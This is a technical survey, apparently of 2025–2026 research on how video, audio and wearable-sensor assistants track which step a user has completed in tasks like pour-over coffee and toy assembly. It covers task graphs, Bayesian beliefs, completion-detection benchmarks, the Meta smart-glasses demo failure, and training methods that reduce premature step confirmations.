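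Detecting mistakes with a learned graph depends on recognising the steps correctly. On recordings of toy assembly, Seminara and colleagues flagged any step whose prerequisites were missing. The average of the F1 scores for correct steps and mistakes was 0.76 with correct step labels, but 0.54 with labels predicted from video. The F1 for mistakes alone fell from 0.62 to 0.28. When someone makes coffee, for example, a system that fails to recognise the grinding step will wrongly flag adding the grounds as a mistake, and one that detects grinding that never happened will miss a real mistake.

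Even these numbers may be weak evidence of how well a method detects mistakes. The test cuts each recording off at its first mistake, and *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule that doesn't use the video gets a perfect score. The F1 scores for the graphs themselves don't have this problem.

### Adding a belief

A tracker can attach a belief to any of these representations. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to the user having finished grinding. Its detector reports "finished" 90% of the time when the step is finished and 15% of the time when it isn't. After one such report, the probability is:

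0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6

A second, independent report raises it again:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9

If the second report had been "not finished", the probability would have dropped to 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.15.

The second calculation works only if the reports are independent, and reports from neighbouring video frames aren't. Each "finished" report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. At eight frames a second, one second of "finished" reports would raise the odds from 1 to 4 against to about 420,000 to 1 in favour. But the eight frames show almost the same picture. If the user has paused with a hand over the grinder and this causes the detector to report "finished" wrongly in the first frame, it will probably make the same error in the other seven. If the eight frames contain no more information than one,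 the probability should stay at 0.6.

ProcAgent's majority vote reduces this problem by turning a group of frames into one candidate. Combining different kinds of evidence helps more. For example, the sound of the grinder stopping doesn't depend on the camera's view, so it is much closer to independent evidence.

A belief takes more data to set up than a plain checklist, because someone has to measure the detector's error rates on labelled recordings. It also can't express more than the representation it is defined over, so a belief over step numbers still can't represent a user who rinses the filter before grinding the beans. A belief over the coffee graph needs a probability for each of the 13 possible sets of completed steps.

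A belief about the user's progress helps less when there are fewer possibilities. Wen and colleagues' system keeps accepted progress separate from a record of actions, and they tested it without each. When they replaced the belief about progress with equal probabilities, the system ranked likely mistakes about as well as before, and its score on cooking videos rose slightly. The system had learned its sequences from correct recordings, and these allowed only 1.01 to 1.18 next steps on average, so the user's position was almost the only source of uncertainty.

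Clearing the record of actions before each step lowered the scores by about a tenth to a seventh. When Wen and colleagues retrained the system without the record, it still did worse on two of the three datasets, though slightly better on the third. Knowing what the user has already done seems to matter more than a precise probability for where they are in the task.

### Describing the objects

Alternatively, the assistant can store the state of the objects instead of the user's actions, for example that the kettle is hot, the filter is wet and the dripper is empty. It updates these facts by looking at the objects or by assuming that a completed step had its normal effect. Bohus and colleagues used the state of the objects to judge steps in SigmaCollab.

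Describing the state of the objects handles some cases that a list of completed steps gets wrong. If the user's partner has already ground the beans, the user never does step 2, but the coffee is ready to add. If the user adds the grounds and then tips them out again, the list still shows step 5 as complete, while the object description shows an empty dripper.

But some steps leave no visible trace. Wet grounds look much the same after 10 seconds as after 30, so the assistant still needs a timer. Once the user has poured water over the coffee, the filter is wet whether or not they rinsed it first, so a description of the current state can't show that they skipped the rinse.

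An object description also takes a lot of work to write, because someone has to specify which objects matter at each step, what condition they must be in and how the step changes them. The assistant then has to recognise all of those conditions, and even large models sometimes misidentify the objects themselves. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking video in which a vision-language model mistook raisins for coffee and a knife for a spoon.

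### Leaving the state to the language model

The simplest option for a developer is to give a language model the instructions, the conversation and the video, and let it infer which step the user is on. *Pro²Assist* (2026) retrieves a guide from wikiHow, so nobody has to write a graph for each task. Free text can also hold details that a fixed format leaves out, such as "the user spilled some beans and is using a smaller cup".

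In this approach, the history matters as much as the current image. *Pro²Assist* reports that a single moment is often not enough to distinguish similar actions in different steps. In the coffee task, the user pours water in steps 4, 6 and 7, and a close-up of the kettle may look the same in all three.

But a language model can't always keep the whole history. In the test by Liu and colleagues, for example, the video goes back only 60 seconds. If the user rinsed the filter three minutes ago, the video no longer shows it, and the dialogue may contain only the instruction to rinse it. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (2026) likewise prompts models to decide from the current view and their previous guidance. That guidance shows what the assistant told the user to do, but not what the user did.

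The best evidence for letting the model track the state itself comes from Ozsoy and colleagues. They gave a vision-language model cooking videos and a numbered list of steps, with no training on those recipes. The model divided each video into actions, matched them to the list and marked the mistakes. On EgoPER, a set of videos that includes a coffee recipe, it scored 84.1 for detecting errors. The best of the trained systems, which uses a task graph, scored 79.7. Replacing the list in the prompt with a graph lowered the model's score slightly, to 82.5 and 81.4 for two ways of writing the graph. The researchers suggest that listing the dependencies makes the model less accurate because one early error affects everything that follows.

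These results don't transfer directly to live guidance. The model saw the whole video before answering, so it could use later events to interpret earlier ones. The comparison between the list and the graph also used errors that are visible within a single step, such as putting a tortilla on the table instead of the cutting board. A graph helps little with these errors because they don't depend on order. For omitted steps, which require tracking the whole task, the trained system with a graph scored higher, 75.1 to 72.1.

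The same study gives a reason to keep some explicit state. When Ozsoy and colleagues asked the model to mark the mistakes without first dividing the video into actions, its score fell from 84.1 to 79.2. The list of actions it normally writes is close to a record of actions, though nobody designed a data structure for it.

*ProcAgent* offers more direct support for explicit state. It compares the full system with a single model that answered questions from the five most recent frames. Language models acting as judges rated the full system's answers 3.43 out of 5 for helpfulness and the single model's 1.56. But the single model had no task instructions or history, so it couldn't determine how many legs the user had already attached. The comparison shows that an assistant needs the instructions and history, but not that they have to be stored in a finite-state machine.

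The fairest test of whether an explicit state helps would be to run the same current model on the same live video with and without one, but none of these studies does that. Until someone does, a sensible design is to let the model interpret the video and the user's words while ordinary code stores the completed steps and a separate record of actions, much as TWIZ's software kept the step number. A correction can then change one entry without affecting the others.

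A graph is worth adding when the order matters and someone can check the dependencies. ProcAgent's results suggest using the graph to decide when to ask the user, because strict rules can reject correct work when perception is poor. If a task has no prepared checklist, the model could write one from the recipe at the start and show it to the user, who can correct it before cooking.

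## How can an assistant tell that a step is finished?

A checklist or a graph is only as accurate as the events that update it. An assistant can learn that a step is over from the user's words, a camera, a microphone, a motion sensor or a clock. Each works for some of the coffee steps and fails for others.

| Evidence | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "done" | The user remembers to speak | The user is mistaken, or says "OK" to mean "I heard you" |
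| Video from a worn camera | The filter is visible in the dripper | A sleeve hides the dripper, or the user looks away |
| Sound | The grinder stops because the beans are ground | The grinder stops because it has jammed |
| Wrist motion | The user turns a hand grinder | The grinder is electric, or the watch is on the other wrist |
| A timer | The step has a fixed length, like the 30-second wait | The length depends on the user |

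Some steps have no visible end. A screw looks much the same on the last quarter-turn as on the one before, so a camera can't show whether it is tight. The assistant can detect that the user's hand has stopped turning, or that the usual time has passed, but someone who gives up on a stiff screw also stops turning it. If a loose screw would be dangerous, the assistant needs a measurement, such as a torque wrench reading, or has to ask the user to check.

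### The state of the world

The SigmaCollab sessions, recorded with the SIGMA headset assistant, contain many gaps between the user finishing a step and saying "next step". In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) used these recordings to test whether general-purpose models could detect the end of a step, so that an assistant could move on by itself. This would save time, and it could also prevent some mistakes, because a user who isn't sure whether a step is right may undo correct work.

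To decide whether a step was finished, the researchers asked whether the objects were in the state they would be in if the user had done that step and all the earlier ones correctly. They had first considered marking when the user finished the instructed action, but this was hard to judge because people did two things at once, lifted the water tank off a coffee machine before filling it, or put a cup on the drip tray and then kept nudging it.

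For step 3 of the pour-over, the assistant can check whether the filter is in the dripper. If it is, the step is finished, though the user may still be smoothing the edges. This check also handles mistakes, because a filter in the mug doesn't count, even if the user has clearly finished putting it there.

Two of the researchers each took half of the recordings and marked the intervals in which the objects were in the correct end state. They could look ahead in the video, and they settled unclear cases together. A step could have one interval, several if the user undid and redid the work, or none. An interval also ended when the user went on to a later step.

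Steps without a visible end needed extra rules. When a user tightened a screw by hand or muddled mint in a shaker, the user was trusted to judge when the step was done, and it counted as complete when they stopped. Roughly measured liquids were also acceptable if the video didn't show the amount. Substitutions were not acceptable. If the instruction named a Boston shaker and the user took a cobbler shaker, the step never reached its correct end state, even if the drink had the right ingredients.

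These rules affect what the scores mean. A model gets credit for noticing that the user has stopped tightening a screw by hand, whether or not the screw is tight. It loses credit if it accepts the other shaker, even though many users would welcome that leniency.

The test excluded steps that followed an incorrect one, interrupted steps, and steps that the camera didn't show well enough. The remaining 1,179 sub-steps lasted from 3 seconds to almost 8 minutes. A real assistant can't exclude difficult steps, so its results would probably be worse.

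### When to ask the model

Andrist and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the models. In the fixed-cadence method, software queries the model every second about whether the user has probably completed the step. The prompt contains the instruction, the time elapsed and the dialogue since the step began, and some versions add a camera image or up to ten seconds of video. The assistant would move on at the first "yes". This method took about 27 queries per sub-step on average.

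With a one-time prompt, the model estimates at the start how long the step will take, and the assistant moves on when that time is up. This takes little compute, but the assistant doesn't adjust to what the user does after the estimate.

Dynamic prompting also starts with a time estimate, but the model checks the scene before the assistant moves on. For example, the model might allow 40 seconds for grinding, then check a new image and either mark the step complete or add ten more seconds.

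The researchers used two main measures. The first is the share of the possible time that the assistant would have saved:

share of time saved = (end of step − decision) / (end of step − start of first correct interval)

Suppose the filter is in place after 10 seconds and the user says "next" after 20. An assistant that moves on at 12 seconds saves 8 of the 10 possible seconds, or 80%. If it moves on at 7 seconds, it is running ahead of the user.

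The other measure is the percentage of sub-steps with a premature intervention, in which the assistant would have moved on while the objects weren't in the correct end state, including when the user had done the step wrong. Each cell below gives premature interventions (lower is better), then time saved (higher is better).

| Model | Image every second | One estimate at the start | Estimate, then check |
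|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 94.1% / 14.4% | 68.0% / 24.4% | 3.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 50.0% / 26.3% | 57.4% / 23.9% | 25.4% / 23.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.4% / 32.6% | 51.7% / 27.0% | 48.8% / 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% / 32.3% | 58.1% / 26.1% | 32.3% / 26.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% / 40.1% | 51.7% / 25.6% | 11.0% / 31.9% |

With dynamic prompting, Llama's error rate was only 3.0% because it hardly ever declared a step complete, so it also saved almost no time. Gemini with dynamic prompting has the best balance between errors and time saved. Even so, if its errors were independent, 56% of attempts to make coffee in seven steps (1 − 0.89⁷) would include at least one premature instruction.

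The researchers also tried a rule that ignores the user and waits for the time an expert needed for the same step, plus a fixed margin. With no margin, it was premature in 39.6% of sub-steps and saved 35.8% of the time. With a 20-second margin, the figures were 11.8% and 19.7%. Gemini's dynamic result is clearly better than that, and GPT-5.4's result with images is clearly better than the rule with a ten-second margin (18.7% and 23.6%). Most other combinations did no better than the timing rule, although the rule needs an expert recording of every step.

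Accuracy on single queries poorly predicted the assistant's behavior. Gemini with video had the highest accuracy (82.6%) and saved the most time (45.3%), but it was premature in 47.9% of sub-steps. This is partly because errors accumulate over repeated queries. If a model is queried once per second during a 20-second step and wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" before the step ends is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%, assuming independent errors. One wrong "yes" is enough to trigger the next instruction. Requiring two or three "yes" answers in a row can reduce this problem, but it also reduces the time saved.

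More context didn't always help. When the prompt included a record of when the user was reading the display, all five models were premature less often than with the dialogue alone. For Gemini, the rate fell from 39.9% to 28.8%. That makes sense, because someone still reading an instruction probably hasn't carried it out. But when the prompt included an image of the scene after an expert had completed the step, all four models tested with it were premature more often than with the user's image alone. Perhaps they sometimes confused the expert's finished work with the user's.

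The experiment used recordings, so it doesn't show how users would react to a premature instruction. The results also leave out the time the models take to answer, although the researchers excluded slow reasoning models. In the filter example, a three-second delay would cut the time saved from 80% to 50%.

### Recognising completed steps in assembly

The models in that study had no training on the particular tasks. In *IndustReal*, Schoonbeek, Houben and colleagues (2023) instead trained a detector on one object, a 3D-printed toy car. They also defined procedure step recognition, the task of listing the steps a person has completed correctly so far, in order of completion. Ordinary action recognition only labels what the person is doing, and someone can spend a minute on a screw without fastening it.

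In the recordings, 27 people wearing headsets assembled the car or replaced some of its parts. The detector processes one video frame at a time and classifies the car's assembly state, written as a row of numbers. Each component gets 1 if it is installed correctly, 0 if it isn't installed yet, and −1 if it is installed wrongly. When the state changes, the software works out which steps must have happened in between. In the coffee task, an empty dripper followed by a dripper with a wet filter would imply that the user had placed the filter and rinsed it.

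Three scores describe how well a system does this. Order similarity compares the reported sequence with the real one:

order similarity = 1 − (edits needed to make the sequences match) / (number of steps completed)

The score can't go below zero. Suppose the user does the seven coffee-making steps in order, but the system reports 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7. Swapping 3 and 2 corrects the report, so the score is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. The system is scored against what the user did, so a user who grinds the beans late doesn't lower its score.

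For the F1 score, a reported step is correct if the report comes at or after the true completion, however late. An early report is a false alarm. A system could therefore get a perfect F1 by reporting every step at the end of the recording, though it would be useless as a guide. The average delay of the correct reports measures this lateness, but a system can shorten it by missing the steps that are slowest to recognise.

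The simplest version of the system reported a step as soon as the detected state changed. It had an F1 of 0.78 and an average delay of 14.9 seconds. A second version accumulated confidence over several frames before reporting a step, which raised F1 to 0.86 and the delay to 22.3 seconds. A third version also restricted its reports to steps that the procedure allowed at that point. This raised F1 to 0.88 and order similarity from 0.73 to 0.80, while the delay stayed almost the same.

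On recordings that contained errors, the best F1 fell to 0.82. In one case, a participant used a nut where a screw belonged, and the detector classified the car as correctly finished.

Most of the delay comes from waiting until the detector has a clear view of the whole car. The researchers had asked participants to take their hands away after each step, which a cook is unlikely to do. *Learning to Recognize Correctly Completed Procedure Steps in Egocentric Assembly Videos* (Schoonbeek, Hung and colleagues, 2025) presents STORM-PSR, a system designed to reduce this problem by adding a second network to the detector. This network examines a clip of about 26 seconds and predicts directly which components the user has just completed. It needs to see only the front wheel to recognise that the wheel is on. STORM-PSR averages the two outputs and reports a step when the accumulated confidence is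 high enough.

In one recording, the detector registered two steps about 77 seconds (765 frames) late because hands blocked its view. The second network recognised both steps without a full view of the car, but it also reported steps that hadn't happened. The researchers tested each part on the toy car and on MECCANO, a set of recordings of people building a toy motorcycle. Their figures for the older detector differ slightly from the original figures.

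| Recordings and system | Order similarity | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, detector alone | 0.797 | 0.891 | 21.0 s |
| Toy car, second network alone | 0.497 | 0.506 | 14.2 s |
| Toy car, STORM-PSR | 0.812 | 0.901 | 15.5 s |
| Motorcycle, detector alone | 0.354 | 0.545 | 99.8 s |
| Motorcycle, second network alone | 0.206 | 0.247 | 120.3 s |
| Motorcycle, STORM-PSR | 0.377 | 0.497 | 88.6 s |

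Combining the two improved every score on the toy car. On the motorcycle, the delay became shorter but F1 fell, so some of the gain in speed may come from missing slow steps. Nobody had asked the people building the motorcycle to show their work to the camera, so these recordings are closer to ordinary use. An assistant that notices a finished step a minute and a half late can still keep a log, but it is too slow to guide someone through a task like making coffee.

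The delay comes from missing evidence, so faster hardware wouldn't fix it. The 2023 system processes 178 frames a second and STORM-PSR processes 75, both on data-centre graphics processors, while the headset recorded only ten. The system by Wen and colleagues, which updates its estimate of progress whenever it predicts that a step has ended, also runs at 58 to 70 frames a second. Training can't remove the delay entirely, since even the annotators can't always identify the exact frame in which a nut becomes tight.

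### Tracking without a camera

A smartwatch doesn't need a clear view, and many people already wear one. The furniture assistant that counts screws uses a watch's microphone and motion sensor (IMU) (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU*). About once a second, a neural network estimates whether the user is sanding, drilling, screwing, unscrewing or lifting. The table's frames take vertical screws and its legs go in horizontally, so the assistant tells them apart by the direction of the wrist's acceleration.

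Counting is sensitive to recognition errors. If the assistant recognised each screw 90% of the time, it would count all ten frame screws correctly in only about 35% of assemblies (0.9¹⁰). The real recogniser sometimes mistakes screwing for sanding or drilling and, in the cooking version, stir-frying for chopping. Mahfuz and colleagues warn that turning a doorknob could register as turning on the stove, and that a watch can't easily distinguish chopped radishes from chopped carrots.

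The system runs on the watch and a small computer nearby, without a cloud service. To keep the delay short, the language model receives only the five latest conversation entries. The researchers tested its guidance on generated conversations in which a script supplied the user's activities, so the scores don't reflect errors in detecting those activities, such as miscounting screws.

The PrISM project at Carnegie Mellon University uses similar sensors but relies less on recognising each action. *PrISM-Tracker* (Arakawa, Yakura and colleagues, 2022) combines the watch's output with a graph of how often one step follows another and how long each step usually takes. The tracker then looks for the most probable sequence of steps. For example, if the watch picks up pouring just after the user has added the grounds, step 6 is much more likely than the other two pouring steps.

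The tracker was tested on 15 people making a latte in 19 steps and on 23 skin cancer patients practising wound care in 12. Adding the graph raised frame-level accuracy, the share of short time slices assigned to the right step, from 57.1% to 71.0% for the latte and from 37.3% to 56.7% for wound care. Long steps count for more in this measure because they contain more slices. An F1 score that weights every step equally was only 52.9% for the latte, which suggests that the tracker often gets the short steps wrong.

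When the tracker is unsure, it can ask the user which step they are on. Two questions per session improved accuracy by 4.4% for making a latte and 15.6% for wound care, but the answers were simulated and always correct. Real answers would probably help somewhat less, because in a separate test a language model identified the step from patients' spoken descriptions with 85.1% accuracy.

*PrISM-Observer* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goel, 2024), a later system from the project, avoids some of these errors by forecasting when a step is due. It averages the remaining time over all the paths the user might take to that step, and starts a timer when the forecast becomes fairly certain. It can remind the user shortly before the step is due, or ask "Have you done it?" shortly afterward if the watch hasn't detected the step.

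The forecasts were still off by an average of 61.5 seconds for cooking an egg and a sausage, compared with 119.5 seconds for forecasts made at the start without sensor data. For the latte, the average error fell from 50.1 to 22.3 seconds. For wound care, it hardly changed (26.8 to 24.1 seconds), because patients follow a fixed order and many of the steps produce similar watch data.

The system handles its errors partly by using different messages for different steps. When the watch doesn't detect a step, this indicates that the user forgot it only if the watch normally detects that step. The watch usually detects hand-washing, so the system can wait and then ask whether the user has done it. It rarely detects a few drops of water falling into the pan, so the system reminds the user in advance. Asking about a missed step, rather than stating that the user forgot it, also makes a false alarm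 easy to dismiss.

In a trial with ten people, a cooking reminder system correctly handled 22 of 25 chances to ask about a forgotten step. Participants rated 20 of 27 messages at least five out of seven for accuracy, even though the system's recogniser detects individual steps only about half the time. The trial covered only one dish, and the participants knew they were testing a reminder system.

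In the trial, a laptop processed each 0.2 seconds of data in about 0.13 seconds. The watch alone takes about 1.3 seconds to do the same work, so that version updates its forecast only every three seconds. Both versions stop recording while they play a message, so they could miss a short step the user does during that time.

Adding more sensors doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *Toward Mixed-Initiative Assistance for Real-World Procedures* (Arakawa, 2025), a camera, a smartwatch, radar and other sensors recorded 12 people doing kitchen tasks, including making coffee. The best model identified the current step about 80% of the time. Hands blocked the camera, and loud noises from other people interfered with the microphone. Arakawa therefore proposes using the user's ordinary questions as evidence. Someone who asks what to do after washing a dish reveals roughly where they are in the task without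 having to say "done".

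## Why do assistants run ahead of the user, and what prevents it?

On 17 September 2025, chef Jack Mancuso cooked with Meta's smart glasses in a company demonstration before a live audience. The glasses were running Live AI, an assistant that receives a continuous stream of what the wearer sees. Mancuso asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. According to the transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference*, the assistant began listing ingredients, and he cut in to ask what he should do first. When he repeated the question, it replied that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear. Quartz's *Meta’s Connect demo was supposed to be “legendary”* reported that the bowl in front of him was empty. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* (Lutz, 2025) also describes the assistant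 suggesting steps for a sauce he hadn't started.

Mancuso and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi. But Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, later said that Mancuso's spoken command had started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building, according to Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures*. Meta had routed the assistant's traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, and all those glasses overloaded the server. This hadn't happened in rehearsal because fewer people were wearing the glasses.

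An overloaded server could explain the long pauses, but it doesn't obviously explain why the assistant skipped ahead to the pear. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* points out that Bosworth didn't say why the assistant treated the ingredients as already mixed. It suggests that the server may have returned stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. The transcript also fits a simpler explanation that doesn't require a server fault. The assistant had just been describing the sauce, and it may have confused describing a step with the user completing it. Nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is right.

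### Where the early "done" comes from

*Streaming Video Instruction Tuning* (2025) explains that video models have traditionally been trained on complete recordings, with the whole video, a question and the answer supplied together. If the question is whether the user rinsed the filter, the video already includes the rinse, so the model never has to learn when the answer became "yes". A live assistant faces the same question while the user is still pouring. The paper instead cuts each training video into segments and places the answer where the model has enough information to give it. When the model detects something relevant but incomplete, the correct output is a standby marker.

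*PACE* (2026), a paper on when to answer questions about live video, distinguishes several kinds of premature answer. Some come from noise in the model's output, and others are stable but have no support in the video. The hardest to catch are answers that the video supports so far but that later events will change. For example, a model asked how many seasonings a recipe uses may answer "two", which agrees with every frame until the third seasoning appears. Examining the answer more closely can't reveal the error. The same problem arises during the wait in step 6 of the coffee task, because a user who has wetted the grounds and put down the kettle looks finished with 25 seconds still to go.

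Neither paper establishes that training on whole videos causes early answers, which would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained that way. Ordinary accuracy scores also make early answers easy to overlook. *StreamReady* (Azad, Vineet and Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which several models have similar accuracy but very different scores once early and late answers lose points.

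Repeated checking makes an assistant more likely to run ahead, even if it checks every five seconds instead of every second. If each check has a 2% chance of a false "done" and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "done" is 1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5% in a one-minute step and 82% in a task with seven such steps.

Language models can also run ahead without any video. A chat model asked "How do I make pour-over coffee?" will often list all seven steps, which is a good answer for someone reading at a desk, but someone holding a kettle will remember perhaps two. The conversation history now contains all seven steps, possibly including some the user never heard because they interrupted. If the model infers progress from that history, it may continue from the wrong step. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the model one step at a time and storing the user's progress separately.

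That separate record should change only when the user carries out a step. A record based on the last instruction given, like the one Le and colleagues used, gets ahead of the user as soon as the assistant gives an instruction.

An assistant is sometimes right to speak before a step ends. *Pro²Assist* recommends suggesting the next step as the current one nears completion. Andrist and colleagues note that human instructors in the HoloAssist recordings anticipated the right time for the next instruction, usually without the worker having to say anything. During the coffee's 30-second wait, "you'll pour the rest in about ten seconds" is a useful warning, and it does little harm as long as the assistant words it as a preview and doesn't count the wait as complete.

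### When to wait, ask or advance

An assistant with a belief about the current step can compare the costs of these errors. Let p be the probability that the user has finished. Waiting costs 1 if they have, because they stand idle, and nothing if they haven't. Advancing costs 4 if they haven't finished and nothing if they have. Asking "Have you finished?" costs 0.5 in both cases because it interrupts the user. The expected costs are:

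waiting = p

advancing = 4 × (1 − p)

asking = 0.5

The last column of the table shows what happens if the next step is irreversible and a wrong advance costs 20 instead of 4.

| Probability that the step is finished | Wait | Ask | Advance | Advance to an irreversible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

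With the ordinary penalties, the assistant should wait when p is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.875 (1 − 0.5/4), and advance above that. Before an irreversible step, the threshold for advancing rises to 0.975 (1 − 0.5/20), so at p = 0.9 the assistant should ask instead of advancing. The higher threshold would apply at the end of the 30-second wait, because the user can't take back the final pour.

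The assistant can be less cautious when the user can recover from a premature instruction. For example, if it tells the user to place the filter while a few beans are still whole, the user can go back to grinding afterwards. If the penalty for such an error is only 1, the assistant should advance as soon as p exceeds 0.5, and asking never has the lowest expected penalty.

These penalties are invented, and a developer would have to estimate them for each task. The rule also uses only the current check, although five more seconds of video might settle the question without interrupting the user, and it relies on the user answering correctly. If one in ten users who haven't finished says "yes" anyway, asking before an irreversible step at p = 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.7, which is still much less than the penalty of 2 for moving on without asking.

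The bigger difficulty is getting a reliable p. If a model outputs 0.9 in situations where the user has finished the step only 60% of the time, the assistant will advance at a true expected loss of 1.6. Developers therefore need to check on recordings that the step is finished about 90% of the time when the model outputs 0.9.

Some systems use a threshold on visual similarity instead. *Em-Garde* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a request such as "tell me when the water boils" into visible cues, such as vigorous bubbling or sustained steam. A smaller model compares two-second video clips with these cues. When the similarity rises sharply enough, a larger model checks whether a response is appropriate and, if so, writes it. The researchers report that this detects events more accurately than earlier real-time systems. The method should suit boiling water, but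 not the 30-second wait, which has no visible end.

Raising Em-Garde's threshold reduces false triggers but makes missed events more likely, which Zheng and colleagues warn may be unacceptable in healthcare. The risk of missed events is a reason to set a low threshold for warnings, but an instruction to begin an irreversible step needs a high one, so an assistant should use separate thresholds.

### Training a model to wait for evidence

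A threshold helps only if the model's answers depend on what the user has done. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) found that timers that ignore the video score surprisingly well on two cooking benchmarks, and designed a training method that makes elapsed time less useful as a clue. The benchmarks are the cooking dataset by Bhattacharyya and colleagues and Ego-MC-Bench, which contains recordings in which a human coach gives feedback while the cook works.

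Every five seconds, the test software gives the model the current instruction and the video since the step began, up to two minutes. The model must then output whether the step is complete and, if not, whether the user has made a mistake. The main score is completion accuracy, the share of correctly performed steps that the model confirms within 15 seconds of their true end. If the model wrongly reports a mistake at any point during a step, it gets no credit for that step.

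Chen fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, by training it further on examples from the task. After plain fine-tuning on the cooking dataset, the model never raised a mistake alarm, and it confirmed 34.5% of the mistake-free steps more than 15 seconds early, which is outside the margin the test accepts.

Chen's method, Evidence-Contrastive Training, pairs examples that have opposite answers. For a moment when one step has just ended, it finds a moment equally far into another step in the same recording, with at least 20 seconds of that step left. The correct answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. In the coffee task, one example might come 25 seconds into rinsing the filter, when the user has just finished, and the other 25 seconds into grinding the beans, with half a minute to go. The kitchen, the person and the elapsed time are the same, so the model has to use something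 else to tell the examples apart.

A second kind of pair sets a mistake against a mistake-free step that has at least 15 seconds left. Altogether, Chen added 4,068 examples of unfinished steps and 1,159 of mistake-free ones, all from 209 training videos. Training took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. These are the results on the cooking dataset:

| Training | Confirmed too early | Lost to a false alarm | Completion accuracy | Mistake F1 |
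|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 56.3% | 10.5% | 0.15 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.5% | 0% | 52.1% | 0 |
| Revised fine-tuning without pairs | 17.6% | 47.9% | 26.5% | 0.26 |
| Evidence-Contrastive Training | 13.2% | 26.2% | 40.8% | 0.25 |

The low rate of early confirmations in the first row is misleading, because false alarms had already ruined most of the steps. In 83% of the ruined steps, the first false alarm came at the first check, five seconds in, so repeated checking can't be the main cause. In a separate test, the untrained model put the probability of a mistake at 0.80 on average, whether or not there was one. When black frames replaced the mistake-free video, this fell to 0.15. The model seems to have been reacting to the sight of a person working.

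Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the pairs, because plain fine-tuning differed in several other ways. The pairs mainly reduced false mistake alarms, from 18% of checks on mistake-free steps to 7%. To see how much this mattered, Chen replayed the test using completion answers from the model trained without pairs and mistake answers from the model trained with them. With tuned thresholds, this raised completion accuracy from the 31.1% of the model trained without pairs to 40.8%, close to the 42.0% of the model trained with them.

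Early confirmations fell by less, from 17.6% to 13.2% of steps. This probably understates the improvement, because a step with a false alarm can't also count as an early confirmation. Among steps without a false alarm, the share confirmed early fell from about 34% to 18%.

Chen also compared finished and unfinished steps from the same test recording at the same elapsed time. Elapsed time alone would rank half of these pairs correctly, and adding the usual duration of each instruction would raise this to 65%. The models trained with pairs gave the finished step a higher probability of "yes" in 90–92% of cases. Models trained without pairs did so in 87–90% of cases, so fine-tuning on the benchmark's questions is enough to teach a model to recognise a finished step. But the models trained with pairs wrongly answered "yes" to the unfinished step in 6–9% of pairs, compared with 20–22% for those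 trained without them, which is the clearest evidence that the method reduces running ahead.

In another test, Chen replaced each video with a different recording, of the same recipe where possible, but kept the instructions and step times. A timer would have scored the same as before, but the model's completion accuracy fell from 41.2% to 13.4%. Most of the additional failures were late or missing confirmations. For example, with the original video, the model confirmed that a user had finished whisking eggs one second before the step ended. With the wrong video, it did so 129 seconds after the end. Swapping the videos also worsened the results of the model trained without pairs, so the test shows that the answers depend on the video, but not that the pairs are the reason.

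The "no" examples may not need exactly matched times; it seems to matter more that they show steps still in progress. When Chen took them from random moments in the same steps, early confirmations on the cooking dataset stayed at 13%, and completion accuracy was 38.7%.

Running ahead remains common even with the new training. On Ego-MC-Bench, which the model hadn't trained on, it confirmed 16% of mistake-free steps too early, and 40.5% of the longest third, which lasted at least 38 seconds. The 15-second tolerance is also generous for a task like making coffee, where a confirmation halfway through the 30-second wait would count as on time.

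The test also gives the model the true starting point of each step. Without these starting points, completion accuracy on the cooking dataset fell to 16–22%. An assistant in a real kitchen has to find them itself, and confirming one step too early can cause errors in the steps that follow.

### Who decides when to move on

Better models will reduce these errors, but developers still have to choose who decides when to move to the next step. The assistant can wait for the user to tell it to advance, advance automatically, or advance and notify the user, who can then undo the change.

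An assistant that waits for the user to ask for each step avoids most running ahead, but the user has to keep asking. SIGMA, the headset assistant that waits for "next step", divides binding a notebook into 34 sub-steps, so the user has to ask more than 30 times. The system also has to recognise each request correctly. Bohus and colleagues used the smallest version of a speech recogniser to keep delays short, and its word error rate was 20.2%.

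Users can also be wrong about whether they have finished. Of the 80 SIGMA sessions that didn't end in a system failure, 60 ended with the correct result, participants abandoned 12, and in the other eight they reached the last instruction but had made the notebook or drink incorrectly. Waiting for users to say they have finished keeps the assistant from getting ahead of what they believe they have done, but they may be mistaken.

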